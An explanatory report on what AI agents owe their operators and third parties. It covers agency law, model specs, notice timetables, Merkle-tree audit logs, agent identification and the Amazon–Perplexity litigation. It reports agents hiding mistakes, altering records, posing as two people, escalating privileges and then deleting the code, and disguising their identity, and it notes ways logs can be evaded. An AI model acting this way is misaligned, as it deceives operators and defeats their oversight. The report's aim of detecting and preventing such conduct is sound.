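The best-supported explanation for why operators missed the publicly known incidents is that nobody looked at the records in time. Anthropic had the transcripts of all four break-ins and the false tip throughout. METR thinks routine monitoring would have caught everything in its catalogue. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, could have read the agent's public blog at any time. The operators in these cases could have learned what happened without the agent reporting it.

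However, this evidence is somewhat circular, because incidents usually become known when someone eventually reads a record of them. Unread records will therefore look like the main problem even if some agents are successfully hiding their actions. It would also be unfair to call operators lazy when there are millions of transcripts to read, or when the agent was meant to save them time.

There is good evidence that some agents conceal things. The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol's written instructions to hide mistakes, because forgetfulness would not explain writing them. KRDO reports that in AISI's tests, the agent that invented a second reviewer also changed earlier records after someone challenged its actions, and considered continuing under a new identity. Both examples could occur without a lasting plan against the operator. Rewards for answers that look complete could produce the first,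 and pursuing an assigned exercise too single-mindedly could produce the second.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four break-ins. This weakens the idea that agents usually hide what they do, but four incidents are too few to settle the matter, and all happened in tests where the instructions called for an attack.

Intent is also hard to establish from what a model writes. TechRadar describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It inserted code that ran with greater privileges and then deleted itself. Its stated reason was to keep the list of file changes tidy, which an Anthropic researcher called plausible. But Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal activity detected signals associated with concealment. Anthropic says it had substantially reduced such problems by the final release. An operator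 with only the model's explanation would have little basis for deciding whether the model was keeping the list tidy or hiding what it had done.

Asking the agent afterwards doesn't resolve the question either. When Anthropic's researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident, it gave inconsistent answers. It was more willing to acknowledge possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see its replies.

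Poor memory explains less, because it doesn't account for an agent that invents figures and names a false source. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and a model that has lost part of its history can't report what was in it. One of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* kept replying to emails it had already answered. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a missing stopping rule, but the agent evidently wasn't tracking its replies well enough to stop on its own. Memory failures like these could lead to repeated actions, broken restrictions and incomplete reports.

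In everyday use, operators probably miss actions most often because summaries leave out side effects, although the evidence for this is weak. A useful report on 400 actions has to omit nearly all of them, and an agent whose goal is to keep a page online will tend to report on the page. It may not mention the account it opened or the mailing list it handed over, because neither was part of the goal. METR collected incidents serious enough for somebody to write up, and Shapira and colleagues studied agents under attack. Neither compared agents' final reports with their logs across many ordinary tasks, which would be necessary to measure how often this happens.

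## What should an agent have to tell its operator?

No useful report can list everything an agent did, so somebody has to decide what it must include. Estate agents, brokers and employees who sign contracts for their employers can't report everything either, and the law already has rules about what they must report.

### What human agents owe

The standard summary of this law in the United States is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute. The *Restatement* calls a person who acts for someone else the "agent" and the person they act for the "principal". An AI agent's operator is roughly in the principal's position.

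Section 8.09 requires agents to act only within their actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. Agents have actual authority for an action if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to take it. Suppose the research group told a human assistant to use "only our own server". If she moved the download page to an outside host, she would probably break this duty even if she expected the group to be pleased. If the group had said only "keep the page up", she could reasonably have believed that they wanted her to move it, and she would not have broken her duty even if they disliked the result.

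Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal any facts that the principal would want to have or that are material to the agent's duties. The duty covers facts the agent should know as well as facts the agent does know. The assistant would have to mention that she had put the group's payment card on file with a new host, because the group might get a bill, but she wouldn't have to mention that she tried three file names first.

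The duty to inform has two limits. Principals can tell the agent what they do and don't want to hear about, and the agent can withhold a fact if revealing it would violate a superior duty to someone else. A lawyer, for example, can't pass on what another client told her in confidence.

Section 8.12 adds a duty to keep accounts of money and property that the agent receives or pays out for the principal.

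### Where the comparison breaks down

None of these duties binds an AI agent. The Restatement's official comments limit agency to persons who can hold legal rights and duties, and treat computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If the research group's agent hides a purchase, the group can't sue it. A human assistant who did the same could lose her job and have to repay the money, so she has reasons to be open that software lacks.

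In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economic theory of agency to identify problems that AI agents share with human ones, such as knowing things the principal doesn't and having discretion over how to act. But he argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly for systems that make decisions quickly, on a huge scale and in ways nobody can interpret.

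In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. They conclude that the law should apply objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible. A disclosure rule against "intentionally withholding" information would be very hard to apply to a model that left something out of a summary.

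The economic version of the comparison also assumes that agents have their own motives and may withhold information to serve them. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified objective can lead them to withhold information in a similar way. For example, an agent rewarded for completing tasks may not report a failure, even if it has nothing to gain in the human sense.

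Software may also lack the information to judge which facts are material. The human assistant has probably heard colleagues complain about last year's hosting bill, or knows that the ethics committee forbids outside hosts. A model has general information about offices but may have none about this one. The group can partly solve this by listing in advance the facts it wants reported, though an experienced colleague wouldn't normally need such a list.

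The comparison is therefore a fairly good guide to what an agent should disclose, but it provides no way to make the agent disclose it. For an AI agent, the operator has to write the disclosure duty into the task as a requirement, and other software has to check that the agent meets it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec treats authority much as section 8.09 does. The October 2025 version requires a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy" that covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. An agent that can't finish within this scope should tell the user and ask for a wider one. OpenAI adds that "no exceptions apply", even where going further seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope must also have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

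OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The strict rule on scope remains. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which the model proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours before booking a business trip to London. The model may not exceed those limits, even if doing so would benefit the user.

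The rule on side effects has changed more. In 2025 it was a "root" rule, which no user or developer could override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. Users can explicitly override principles at this level. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but mentions an assessment he got from Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change brings the rule closer to human agency law, where principals can decide what they want to be told.

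Under the one part that remains at root level, the model should treat side effects "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if it sees signs that it is in a test. This rule would have applied to the model that published malware on PyPI while describing its surroundings as simulated.

The 2025 text has much more about limiting side effects than about reporting them. It mentions documenting the agent's actions and how to reverse them, but only as one possible precaution around irreversible steps. The new version has a section on supporting human oversight, under which the model should make its actions legible and flag evidence of misalignment. In one of Clubic's examples, an agent that discovers unsupervised tests of AI models has to stop work and alert people.

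These examples still leave a lot to the model's judgment. In another, a user tells the agent to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The agent may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Hardly anyone would disagree, and thezvi complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they are little help with difficult cases. It is less clear whether an agent that got the fee cancelled honestly should mention that it had contacted the airline nine times in the user's name.

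Anthropic relies more openly on judgement. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, it asks Claude to be "proactively transparent" with its principals about its reasoning and anything relevant to safety. It also describes the standards of a good professional, such as honesty about what one did and didn't do and any mistakes one made. Claude should share relevant information by default, but other considerations can outweigh this, including a business's legitimate reasons for withholding something.

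That exception could affect the research group. If the group uses an agent that another company built on Claude, Anthropic counts the company as the operator and the group as a user. The company could have ordinary commercial reasons to limit what the agent tells customers, for example by not letting it name the company's suppliers. But the group might want to know who those suppliers are if one of them received the group's data.

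Neither document contains a timetable or a list of facts that an agent must always report. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines, as was the case with the earlier version.

### A timetable of notices

The timetable below combines material from the Restatement and the two companies' documents. None of them contains it in this form, and the deadlines are untested suggestions.

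| When | What the agent reports | What the notice includes |
|---|---|---|
| Before it acts | Opening an account | The service, the name and email address on the account, the likely cost and the closing date |
| Before it acts | Using a credential for a new purpose | The credential, what it was for, what the agent now wants to do with it, and for how long |
| Before it acts | Publishing something new | The exact text or file, the destination, the name on it, and what the operator could take back |
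| Within an hour of noticing | Any overreach, and any error that affects outsiders, costs money or can't be undone | What happened, who is affected, what the agent has done since, and what it doesn't know |
| Every week | Spending, refused requests and smaller side effects | Totals, with references to the log |
| At the end | A closing inventory | Every account, token, service, scheduled program and cost, and who has to deal with each |

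An advance notice doesn't replace permission. If the operator hasn't authorised new accounts, the agent must ask and wait for approval. If it has, the agent can send the notice and go ahead after a set delay, such as two hours during the working day, so that someone has a chance to object.

The rule about credentials covers changes that other controls can easily miss. Suppose the group gives its agent a mailbox login so it can read visitors' questions, and the agent uses it to reset the hosting account's password. The mail provider sees an ordinary login, and the agent has gained no new access to the mailbox. In a similar example from Clubic, an agent may pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the supplier's bank details change, because fraudsters often begin by requesting such a change.

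"Publishing something new" does not include routine repairs. The agent could restore an approved file without a separate notice, but it would have to send one before uploading a different file or writing to the people who had downloaded the old one.

An agent that has exceeded its scope should notify the operator before it tries to repair the damage, unless the operator approved the repair in advance as an emergency step. A repair may itself exceed the scope, and it can destroy evidence, for example if the agent deletes an account it shouldn't have opened along with the messages it sent from there. The agent should also report failed attempts, because an agent that tried and failed to reach a forbidden site may succeed next time.

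A one-hour deadline that starts when the agent notices a problem doesn't help if the agent never notices it, so the software that enforces the scope should send its own alert when it blocks something. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring, and an operator needs some of each. A log can run continuously, while people read a weekly summary and hear about serious events as they happen.

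An agent has to treat work it delegates to other agents as its own. OpenAI's 2025 text requires an agent to ensure that its sub-agents work under the same scope and obey any order to stop. The new version also prohibits models from using delegation to get around restrictions. If the group's agent asks a second agent to find a monitoring service and the second agent opens an account there, the group should get the same notice as if the first agent had opened it.

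### A closing report for the download page

At noon on day 31, the research group's agent might send the report below. The details are invented. In this example, the group had approved an account with a service that checks whether the page is online, and Maria is responsible for the page.

> **Needs attention.** The file that was online from day 1 to day 17 contained home addresses, and 143 people downloaded it. The agent noticed the addresses at 09:10 on day 17 and asked to take the page offline, but the software blocked the request. Maria removed the file at 14:40, and a corrected file went online the next morning. Nobody has contacted the people who downloaded the old one, and the agent doesn't have their names. **Outside the scope.** On day 5, the agent switched on the monitoring service's public status page, which nobody had approved. It noticed this on day 6, told Maria within the hour,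 and switched the page off when she replied. **Result.** The download page was available for all but about 20 hours of the 30 days.

| Item | State now | What the group has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Download page | Offline since noon | Nothing |
| Monitoring account, registered to the group's own email address | Open, free plan, no payment card | Close it from the settings page |
| Upload identity "dataset-uploader" | Credentials expired at noon | Remove it from the hosting account |
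| The link-checking agent's tokens | All expired | Nothing |
| Daily link check | Stopped | Nothing |
| Costs | $11.40 of the $20 budget | Check the host's final bill on day 35 |

The report would also have been accurate if it had begun with "97% uptime," but a busy reader might have stopped there. Its most urgent fact has little to do with the goal the group gave its agent. The operator should therefore set the order of the sections, with problems before results.

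Software should fill in as much of the inventory as it can, using the token issuer's record of valid tokens and the host's record of charges. The agent is still useful for explaining the entries, such as why it needed a monitoring account.

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is also interested in similar reports. In October 2026, it opened a call for evidence on AI agents that runs until 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests, eight of them about transparency. One is about summaries after a task and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. The ICO plans to use the answers in its guidance and in a statutory code, but the call for evidence does not yet create a legal requirement to send a closing report.

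### Why the operator also needs a log

An agent that invents figures or writes itself notes about hiding mistakes can still write a closing report that looks fine. The operator therefore also needs an audit log that the agent can't edit, in which the surrounding software records each action.

Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to delegate a limited task, see what an agent did with their authority, step in while it works, and contest the result. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all of this. Their description of a tool call is a good template for a log entry. It includes the chain of people and agents behind the call, the operation, its target and details, the scope that applied, the time and session, and where the information behind the decision came from.

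The group could use such an entry to understand how its mailing list reached an outside company on day 6. The entry might show that the main agent uploaded the file to a monitoring service, that nothing in the agent's scope allowed this, and that the agent had just read a help page asking for "people to notify". The group would then know that the page had probably influenced the agent.

The log usually won't contain the model's full reasoning. According to OpenAI's 2025 text, some of its models reason in a hidden message, which users and developers see at most in summary. An operator can therefore record what the agent did but often has to guess why.

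A log also needs protection against later changes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, describes PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions on a person's own computer. It uses a Merkle tree, the same structure that protects public records of websites' security certificates. It works like this:

1. The software calculates a fingerprint of each log entry, like those it stores for the group's approved files.
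2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a new fingerprint of each pair.
3. It repeats this until only one fingerprint, called the root, is left. Altering any entry changes the root.

Someone who has the root can check that an entry is in the log without reading the rest. They need the entry and one other fingerprint for each level of the tree, which is about log₂ n fingerprints for n entries. Zhang calls this an inclusion proof. A log with 10,000 entries has 14 levels, and 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each add up to 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports. The 12,000 actions that the group's agent takes in a month would also need 14 levels, which can hold up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 entries. A consistency proof, which is similarly small, shows that an older version of the log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one.

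The group could email the root to a colleague at another university every evening. If someone went back in week three and changed the entry for day 6, the log would no longer match the roots the colleague had received from day 6 onward. Keeping the log takes little computing time, because PunkGo can record about 400 actions a second, as many as the group's agent takes in a day.

These proofs have limits that the word "tamper-evident" can easily hide:

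- **Someone with full control of the computer can rebuild the log.** They can stop the program, change the stored entries and calculate a new tree. PunkGo doesn't currently defend against this. Roots stored elsewhere would expose a change to older entries, but not to anything added since the last root went out.
- **Two people can receive different logs.** Each version can pass its own checks, so the readers have to compare roots with each other.
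- **The log covers only actions that go through it.** If the agent can also use a browser with a saved password, the log can be perfectly intact and still miss an account the agent opened there.
- **A true record can contain a false statement.** When an agent runs a program, PunkGo stores the fingerprint that the agent submits for the result. The log proves that the agent submitted it, but not that it is correct.

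The evidence for PunkGo is also limited, because Zhang designed, built and tested the system, and the arguments for its guarantees are sketches that no software has checked. But the underlying method is well established, and the limits above would apply to any similar log.

The group should also compare its log with records that neither the group nor the agent controls, such as the host's record of who uploaded each file and the payment company's record of charges. If the agent's report lists one account but the card statement shows two subscriptions, the group has found a discrepancy without reading thousands of log entries.

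A log also has to last long enough for someone to find the problem. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Anthropic needed 72 days to find its model's false murder tip, so a six-month log would still have contained it. But one of the break-ins by its models went unnoticed for about seven months. For a small task like the download page, storing the log for a year would cost very little, although keeping other people's data that long is harder to justify.

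### Too many notices

Too many notices can cause the same fatigue as too many approval prompts. OpenAI recognises this problem in the case of scopes, which it says shouldn't be so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming every request.

The timetable produces fewer messages than it might seem. In the month that the sample report describes, Maria would have received 11:

- three before the agent opened the monitoring account or published a new file;
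- three about the status page, the home addresses and an upload that the software refused;
- four weekly reports and the closing report.

In the same month, the agent might have taken about 3,000 actions that changed or sent something.

With many agents, though, the total becomes too high for one person. Fifty similar agents would send 550 messages a month, or about 25 each working day. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one person can supervise well, and say finding the equivalent number for AI agents is crucial. Until someone does, an operator could test whether a reader is overloaded by including an occasional false notice about a serious problem and counting how many the reader catches. If the reader misses several, the operator needs more readers or fewer agents, either of which would probably help more than shorter notices.

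An operator can also waive some notices, which is reasonable for small costs or routine publications on the operator's own site. Waiving notice of overreach is much riskier, because the operator then wouldn't be told about actions they didn't authorise. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask, and by their own account didn't read its attack on the maintainer before it went online.

### Other people's privacy

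A complete record of an agent's work also covers everyone it dealt with. If the group's agent answers visitors' questions, its log may contain their names, email addresses and occasionally something about their health. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI the ICOs early thoughts on the data protection implications* (2026) summarises the ICO's early concerns, which include agents that process more personal data than their task needs and purposes so broad that they allow almost anything. Logging everything in case it is useful would be hard to defend against either concern.

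The agent can usually report an event without repeating the private details. The notice about the dataset has to mention that the data included home addresses, but it shouldn't list them. Clubic describes a similar rule for messages to outsiders. In its example, if a user has privately told ChatGPT about her pregnancy and asks it to write to her colleagues about changing the restaurant, the model should mention only dietary restrictions.

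The log is more difficult, because software that prevents anyone from removing entries also makes it hard to delete personal data. One solution is to store messages separately and put only their fingerprints in the log. The group can then delete a visitor's message if she asks, and the log will still pass its checks. The software should add a random value to each message before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value along with the message. Otherwise, someone could work out a short message, such as a phone number, from its fingerprint by trying every possibility.

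Deleting the message also prevents anyone from checking later what it contained. The group might therefore keep messages for 90 days and the other entries for a year, with an exception for messages connected to an open complaint.

In some cases, an agent shouldn't tell its operator everything it knows. Suppose an employer's agent is arranging meetings and finds an employee's message to a doctor. Under section 8.11, a human agent could withhold facts that she had a superior duty to protect. An AI agent has no such legal duty, but its operator may have one, and can tell the agent to report only that it opened a private message by mistake. The agent could use this instruction as an excuse to leave things out, so the log should still show that it opened the message.

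### Reports that hide the point

An agent can follow every rule in the timetable and still leave the operator uninformed. "Updated monitoring configuration and contact settings" is arguably a true description of giving the mailing list to an outside company, but Maria couldn't tell from reading it that this had happened. That is so whether the agent was trying to hide something or had just learned to write like a software manual.

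Fixed questions make it harder for an agent to give a vague or false report. The report form could ask "Which personal data left our systems, and who received it?" and accept only a list or the word "none". A vague answer would then be clearly incomplete, and a false one would contradict the log. The form should also ask what the agent tried and failed to do, since agents are likely to leave this out when they describe finished work.

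A second model can compare the report with the log and list any actions that the report doesn't mention. Like Claude Code's classifier, it shouldn't see the agent's explanations at first. It may still miss the same things as the agent, especially if both are the same model, so a person should occasionally check a few log entries against the report. Checking twenty entries, chosen at random from those that record something being sent outside the organisation, would take perhaps ten minutes. This would often miss a single bad action, but it would soon reveal an agent that regularly leaves such actions out of its reports.

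Operators also influence how honest an agent's reports are. If Maria rewrites the agent's instructions every time it admits a mistake, and keeps whichever version produces the fewest admissions, she may end up with an agent that makes as many mistakes but reports fewer of them. She should judge each version by the errors she finds in the log, and give it credit for any it reported before she found them.

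## What are third parties owed, and who answers for the agent?

If the research group's agent admits to Maria that it gave the dataset's mailing list to an outside company, the people on the list still don't know. Most of them have never heard of the agent, and they can't read its log or change its instructions. The company that hosts the download page and the bank that handles a payment also have to deal with an agent that somebody else controls.

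### What outsiders need to know

A third party may need to know that an agent is acting, whom it is acting for, and what that person or organisation has allowed it to do. How much of this the third party needs to know depends on what the agent is trying to do.

| Who deals with the agent | What the agent wants | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A public website | To read a page | Whether the visitor is automated, mainly if it makes many requests |
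| A software maintainer | A review of its code | That an agent wrote the code, and which person will answer questions about it |
| A shop | To place an order | Who will pay, and how much the agent may spend |
| A bank | To make a payment | Which customer sent the agent, which payments the customer allowed, and whether that permission is still valid |
| A correspondent | A reply to an email | That an agent may read the reply, and whom the agent works for |

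People who email a user are easy to overlook because they may never deal with the agent directly. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that an agent with access to a user's inbox may process personal data about people who have never used the service. If a friend writes to the user about an illness, the agent may read that email. A notice at the bottom of the agent's own emails would warn people who reply to it, but not people who write first. The companies involved therefore have to decide whether the agent needs the whole inbox and how to inform the people who email the user.

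### Identifiers and signed requests

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, and not only to the model behind it. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. The paper compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 while also looking up facts about other aircraft of the same type. According to the paper, identifiers are most useful where a system could have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

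In AISI's tests, an agent posed as two people on GitHub. Identifying individual instances wouldn't always reveal that one party was behind both accounts, because an operator could start a separate instance for each. The identifiers would also have to show that both instances had the same operator.

Websites currently rely largely on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to state what software it is. Any program can send any text it likes, so an agent can claim to be an ordinary browser, and a fraudster's program can claim to be a well-known agent. Signed web requests address the second problem. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, which uses an existing standard for signing web messages, they work roughly like this:

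1. The agent's developer creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one of them at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the other key, which the developer keeps secret. The signature covers the name of the site and an expiry time, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere or next week.
3. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature.
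4. The website applies its own rules for that agent, and can admit it, limit it or refuse it.

A valid signature proves only who holds the key. If a company signs for a million customers with one key, the website learns the company's name but not which customer sent the agent or what that customer allowed. To learn that, it would also need something like the signed delegation that South and colleagues propose. Signatures help honest agents identify themselves, but they don't expose dishonest ones, because an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent that is hiding.

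### The privacy cost of naming the operator

People can read most of the web without giving their names. If every agent named its operator in every request, someone who sent an agent to compare addiction clinics would leave their name with each clinic. Advertisers could also combine these records across thousands of sites.

One solution is to give the agent a different pseudonym on each site. The company issuing the pseudonyms would know the operator's name and reveal it only under set conditions, such as a court order. A car's number plate works similarly, since a pedestrian can report it but usually can't look up the driver. The website could still block a pseudonym that caused trouble. But the operator would have to trust the issuer, which would hold a very sensitive list, to refuse improper requests and keep out thieves.

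Rijo reports that the ICO, in its call for evidence on agents, also asks about logs that record an agent's identity next to each action. Investigators could use such logs to find out who was responsible for an incident, without every website learning the operator's name beforehand.

An agent should name its operator when it publishes something, asks a volunteer for time, or makes a contract, because the other side may then need to hold someone responsible. It shouldn't have to when it only reads public pages. Naming the research group would place almost no burden on it, since its name is already on the download page.

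### The dispute over Comet

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting in court over whether a shopping agent may enter a site if the site's owner objects. In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it wouldn't allow this.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit says the dispute centers on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string that revealed its agent, the Assistant. Amazon could have used such a string to block the Assistant. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first detected the Assistant.

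In October 2025, Amazon sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet*. Perplexity argued that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

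On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It required Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and destroy the data it had collected there. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the central question was whether the customer's consent was enough to authorise the agent's access. Chesney decided at this early stage that it wasn't, because Amazon had refused to authorise it. The order probably had little practical effect, since she delayed it for a week and the appeals court then suspended it.

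The Ninth Circuit vacated, or cancelled, the injunction on 4 August. Its decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show, among other things, that Perplexity "accessed" a computer. Smith reasons that the law applies to "whoever" does this, meaning a person or a company, and that the Assistant is only a tool. On this reasoning, the customer used the tool to access Amazon's computers, and Perplexity didn't access them just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The court was also wary of Amazon's interpretation because it could have made customers guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime.

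Perplexity compared Comet to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon reasonably replied that the Assistant chooses which pages to open and which buttons to press, on instructions from Perplexity's servers. The court acknowledged that no earlier case was a perfect match. In 2016, the court had held Power Ventures liable after the company kept sending messages through Facebook despite a letter telling it to stop. That case sounds a lot like Amazon's complaint, but the court had assumed "access" there without discussing it.

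### How narrow the decision is

The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court answered only a small part of that question:

- It decided that Amazon was unlikely to prove "access" on the evidence so far. It didn't decide the whole case.
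- It didn't address the other requirements of the CFAA, so it neither accepted nor rejected Chesney's view that a customer's consent can't replace the site's.
- It left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough, on different facts, to have entered Amazon's servers itself.
- It didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for harm the Assistant causes.
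- It noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) therefore calls the protection for AI developers only potential. The decision is also a poor guide to agents that run on a company's own servers and contact websites from there, because the court relied on the fact that Comet doesn't work that way.

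Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and now relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

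In the latest decision, on 1 December, a federal judge removed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). At this stage a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so Amazon still has to prove them.

### Should a site be able to refuse an agent?

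Amazon has opposed agents from Meta as well as Perplexity. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that apps offering to buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which have the same obligations towards restaurants.

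Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that shared credentials go into secure storage and that Muse can't see people's passwords. The Blaze reports that the department store chain Kohl's and United Airlines have also blocked outside agents.

Sites have good reasons to want some control over agents. A shop may have to process a return when an agent orders the wrong size, and a small forum may not want to pay for the traffic that agents create. A site that can recognise an agent can limit it to safer actions. Many banks, for example, want to limit agents to read-only access.

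But Amazon also has commercial reasons. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*, and advertisers gain little from showing ads to an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle. Amazon has its own shopping agent too. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

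On the other side, EFF, a digital rights group, argues that users operate the Assistant, so Perplexity doesn't access Amazon's site. The court adopted the technical description from a brief that EFF and others had filed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. They have a strong point about criminal law, because it would be absurd for people to risk prosecution over which software they use to shop.

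The argument that a user's agent is the user works less well outside criminal law. Andrew didn't ask his agent to remove a stranger from the gym's waiting list, so it would be odd to say that he did it himself. The argument also has a drawback for users. Perplexity told the court that the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs. If so, customers have the right to bring it into Amazon's store, but they may also have to answer for what it does there.

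Whether an agent must identify itself and whether a site may refuse it are separate questions, although the Comet case involved both. If a large shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, developers will have a reason to disguise theirs. A reasonable compromise would require agents to identify themselves when they buy, write or publish something, and require dominant platforms to justify refusing them, for example by showing that the agents cause fraud or overload the site. Small sites should be freer to refuse, since their customers can easily go elsewhere.

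For now, an operator should tell its agent to stop when a site refuses it, and not to disguise itself to get in. The August ruling doesn't prevent Amazon from closing a customer's account for breaking its terms.

### When an unapproved act binds the operator

If an AI agent buys something without its operator's approval, the seller will want the operator to pay. A human agent's unapproved purchase can bind the principal if the agent had apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes the agent may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

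Suppose Maria tells the hosting company that the agent manages the group's account, and the group pays for three upgrades that the agent orders. She then privately forbids further upgrades, but the agent orders a $300 plan anyway. The host doesn't know about the restriction and has seen the group pay before, so it has a good argument that the group owes the money. But the agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to be authorized.

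Like the Restatement's other rules, this one applies to AI agents only by analogy. A court might reach a similar result more directly by treating the agent's order as the group's own. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did, so the lack of human approval is a weak defence.

These are likely results, though the details would depend on the contract and the country.

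| What happened | Is the group likely to be bound? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a $20 plan that the group had allowed | Yes | The group authorised it |
| It buys a $300 plan after the group paid for three similar ones | Probably | The group's conduct misled the host |
| It registers with a throwaway address and claims to represent the group | Uncertain | The group never dealt with the host, but a court might treat the agent as its tool |
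| It orders 4,000 hard drives instead of four | Less likely | The seller should probably have suspected a mistake |
| It buys an unwanted plan, and the group finds out but keeps using it | Probably | The group accepted the purchase afterwards |

The last case is called ratification. An operator who reads the agent's report, sees an unwanted subscription and leaves it running for two months may have approved it by doing so, which is a good reason to object promptly. Operators can also protect themselves by telling the other side the agent's limits in advance. A host that knows the agent may spend only $20 can hardly claim it believed a $300 order was authorized.

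An operator may also be liable for false information its agent gives. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It based its decision on negligence, so the passenger didn't need to show that the chatbot had authority to change the airline's policy.

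### Who bears a loss at the bank

Some banks have tried to settle the question in their terms. The Blaze reports that Wells Fargo and Citi make customers responsible for an agent's mistakes if they let it access their account and handle their money. If the agent pays the wrong electricity company, for example, the customer would have to try to get the money back.

Such terms can't override the law. In the US, Regulation E limits what consumers lose when someone makes an unauthorised electronic transfer from their account, and banks can't remove this protection by contract. But it generally doesn't cover transfers by someone the customer gave their login to, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. A customer who gave an agent their password may therefore have little protection even without the new terms.

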